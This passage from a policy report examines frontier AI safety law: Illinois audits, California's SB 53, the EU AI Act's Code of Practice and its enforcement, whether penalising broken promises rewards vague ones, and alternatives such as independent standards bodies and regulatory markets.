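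Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

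Congress could still override all three. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge the state AI laws the administration considers most burdensome. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace state AI laws but, as Gallagher points out, did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

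### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties.

A company that signs the Code and follows it has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. One that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when setting a fine. A signatory that ignores the Code risks a penalty because it may be breaking the Act, as breaking the Code is not a separate offence.

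OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Meta and xAI still have to obey the Act if they supply general-purpose models in the EU.

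The EU duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but that does not affect these powers.

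The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer in the first four months, and it may have trouble using its powers well. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents. It also warns that the Act gives developers a lot of discretion and industry a large part in writing the standards, which could weaken the rules. Because the Act largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, the Commission's strongest powers apply mainly to models on sale.

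### Does punishing broken promises reward vague ones?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety standards gives them a reason to word those standards vaguely. Suppose one company promises that outside testers will spend 100 hours attacking each model's safeguards before release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. The first then allows 90 hours and the second allows ten. Only the first has clearly broken its standard, although its model had nine times as much testing.

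Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the main evidence that this happens. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund confirm that the new document exists to meet Anthropic's legal obligations. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If that is right, Anthropic's more detailed commitments are not legally binding.

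When Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, it said it would use the document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law.

This argument has some merit, because if every ambitious goal became a legal duty, a cautious company would probably stop publishing ambitious goals, and the public would learn less about its plans. A single document would also have made it legally riskier for Anthropic to experiment with its policy, which it has revised several times. But by separating the documents, Anthropic chose which of its promises the state could enforce. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, and Gallagher fairly asks what other developers will do if the one with the best reputation for safety treats the law this way.

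Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its SB 53 framework may protect Anthropic less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The policy arguably fits that definition, so an attorney general could claim that it is part of the framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic would reply that the law lets a developer designate its own framework. No court has decided the question.

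The ban on false statements also covers anything a developer says outside the framework about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have run a test under its voluntary policy, it could face a penalty even if the compliance framework never mentioned the test. The ban protects the public against lies about what a company has done, but much less against sincere promises that the company later abandons.

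Companies can also weaken the binding document. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not require an official to approve the change.

The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Anthropic, published fuller frameworks as the American and European legal deadlines approached. Laws like SB 53 can therefore get companies to cover more subjects, though they can also encourage companies to commit to less on each.

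### Setting a minimum

A legislature can limit vagueness by specifying what every framework must contain. The ten topics required by SB 53 help, but a developer can cover a topic without committing to any particular level of safety. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" is somewhat stronger, and the state's financial regulator could make rules on how much detail is enough.

The European Code is more demanding. Its safety chapter names four dangers that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also set their own level of acceptable risk in advance and justify it. But the AI Act requires them to reduce the risks whatever their own policies say, so a vague policy is a weaker defence in Europe than in California.

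Stricter minimums have been hard to pass in the United States. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. He argued that it was out of step with the pace of technological change. SB 53 is its narrower successor. Legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

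### Letting someone else write the standard

Gallagher's preferred answer comes from accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent non-profit, writes the accounting rules for publicly traded American companies. Each company prepares its accounts under those rules, and an outside auditor checks them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board and can punish companies that break the rules. Companies don't choose the rules, so they can't gain anything by making vaguer promises.

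An independent standard would also make audits more useful. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass such an audit because the company designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass.

Standards for AI are harder to write than accounting standards. Accountants had centuries of shared practice to write down, and they broadly agree on what a profit is, while AI experts still disagree about which test results show that a model is dangerous. Many of the people best qualified to write the standard work for the companies it would govern, so an independent board would need enough money to hire them away and rules to stop them from favouring a former employer.

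Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different arrangement, which they call regulatory markets:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses private regulators, which compete to develop the technical rules and tests for achieving that outcome.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators, but can choose which.
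4. The government monitors the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of one that doesn't achieve the outcome.

Private regulators could pay technical staff well and change their methods quickly, and competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to keep developers operating safely. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. The system relies on the government to notice this and withdraw the lenient regulator's licence.

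A government can judge licensed private regulators by results when the results are easy to measure. If it set a maximum crash rate for driverless cars, it could soon see which regulator's clients were exceeding that rate. It can't wait for AI catastrophes to happen, so it would have to judge AI regulators by the quality of their tests and inspections. For that it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them. No such licensed regulators exist yet for frontier AI.

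### The case for letting companies write their own rules

Some supporters of SB 53 think its flexibility is an advantage. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, for the view that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

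If a law written in 2023 had required the quick tests for biological weapons risk then in use, developers would still have to run them, even though Anthropic now finds their results inconclusive. Following the law exactly might leave a company less time for better tests.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes that companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. What governments learn can then inform stricter laws. Ball advised on the report, and one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, but most of the contributors work for universities, research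 groups or non-profits.

This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against an independent standards body, which could revise its rules more often than a legislature can. It is also compatible with the tests, audits and embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposed law.

The approach depends on the government's ability to verify companies' claims, and Ziosi and the other writers say California needs more capacity for evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Under SB 53, incident reports and risk summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law gives the office no power to enter a laboratory, test a model or order an audit, so the office has to judge a company's safety mainly from documents the company wrote.
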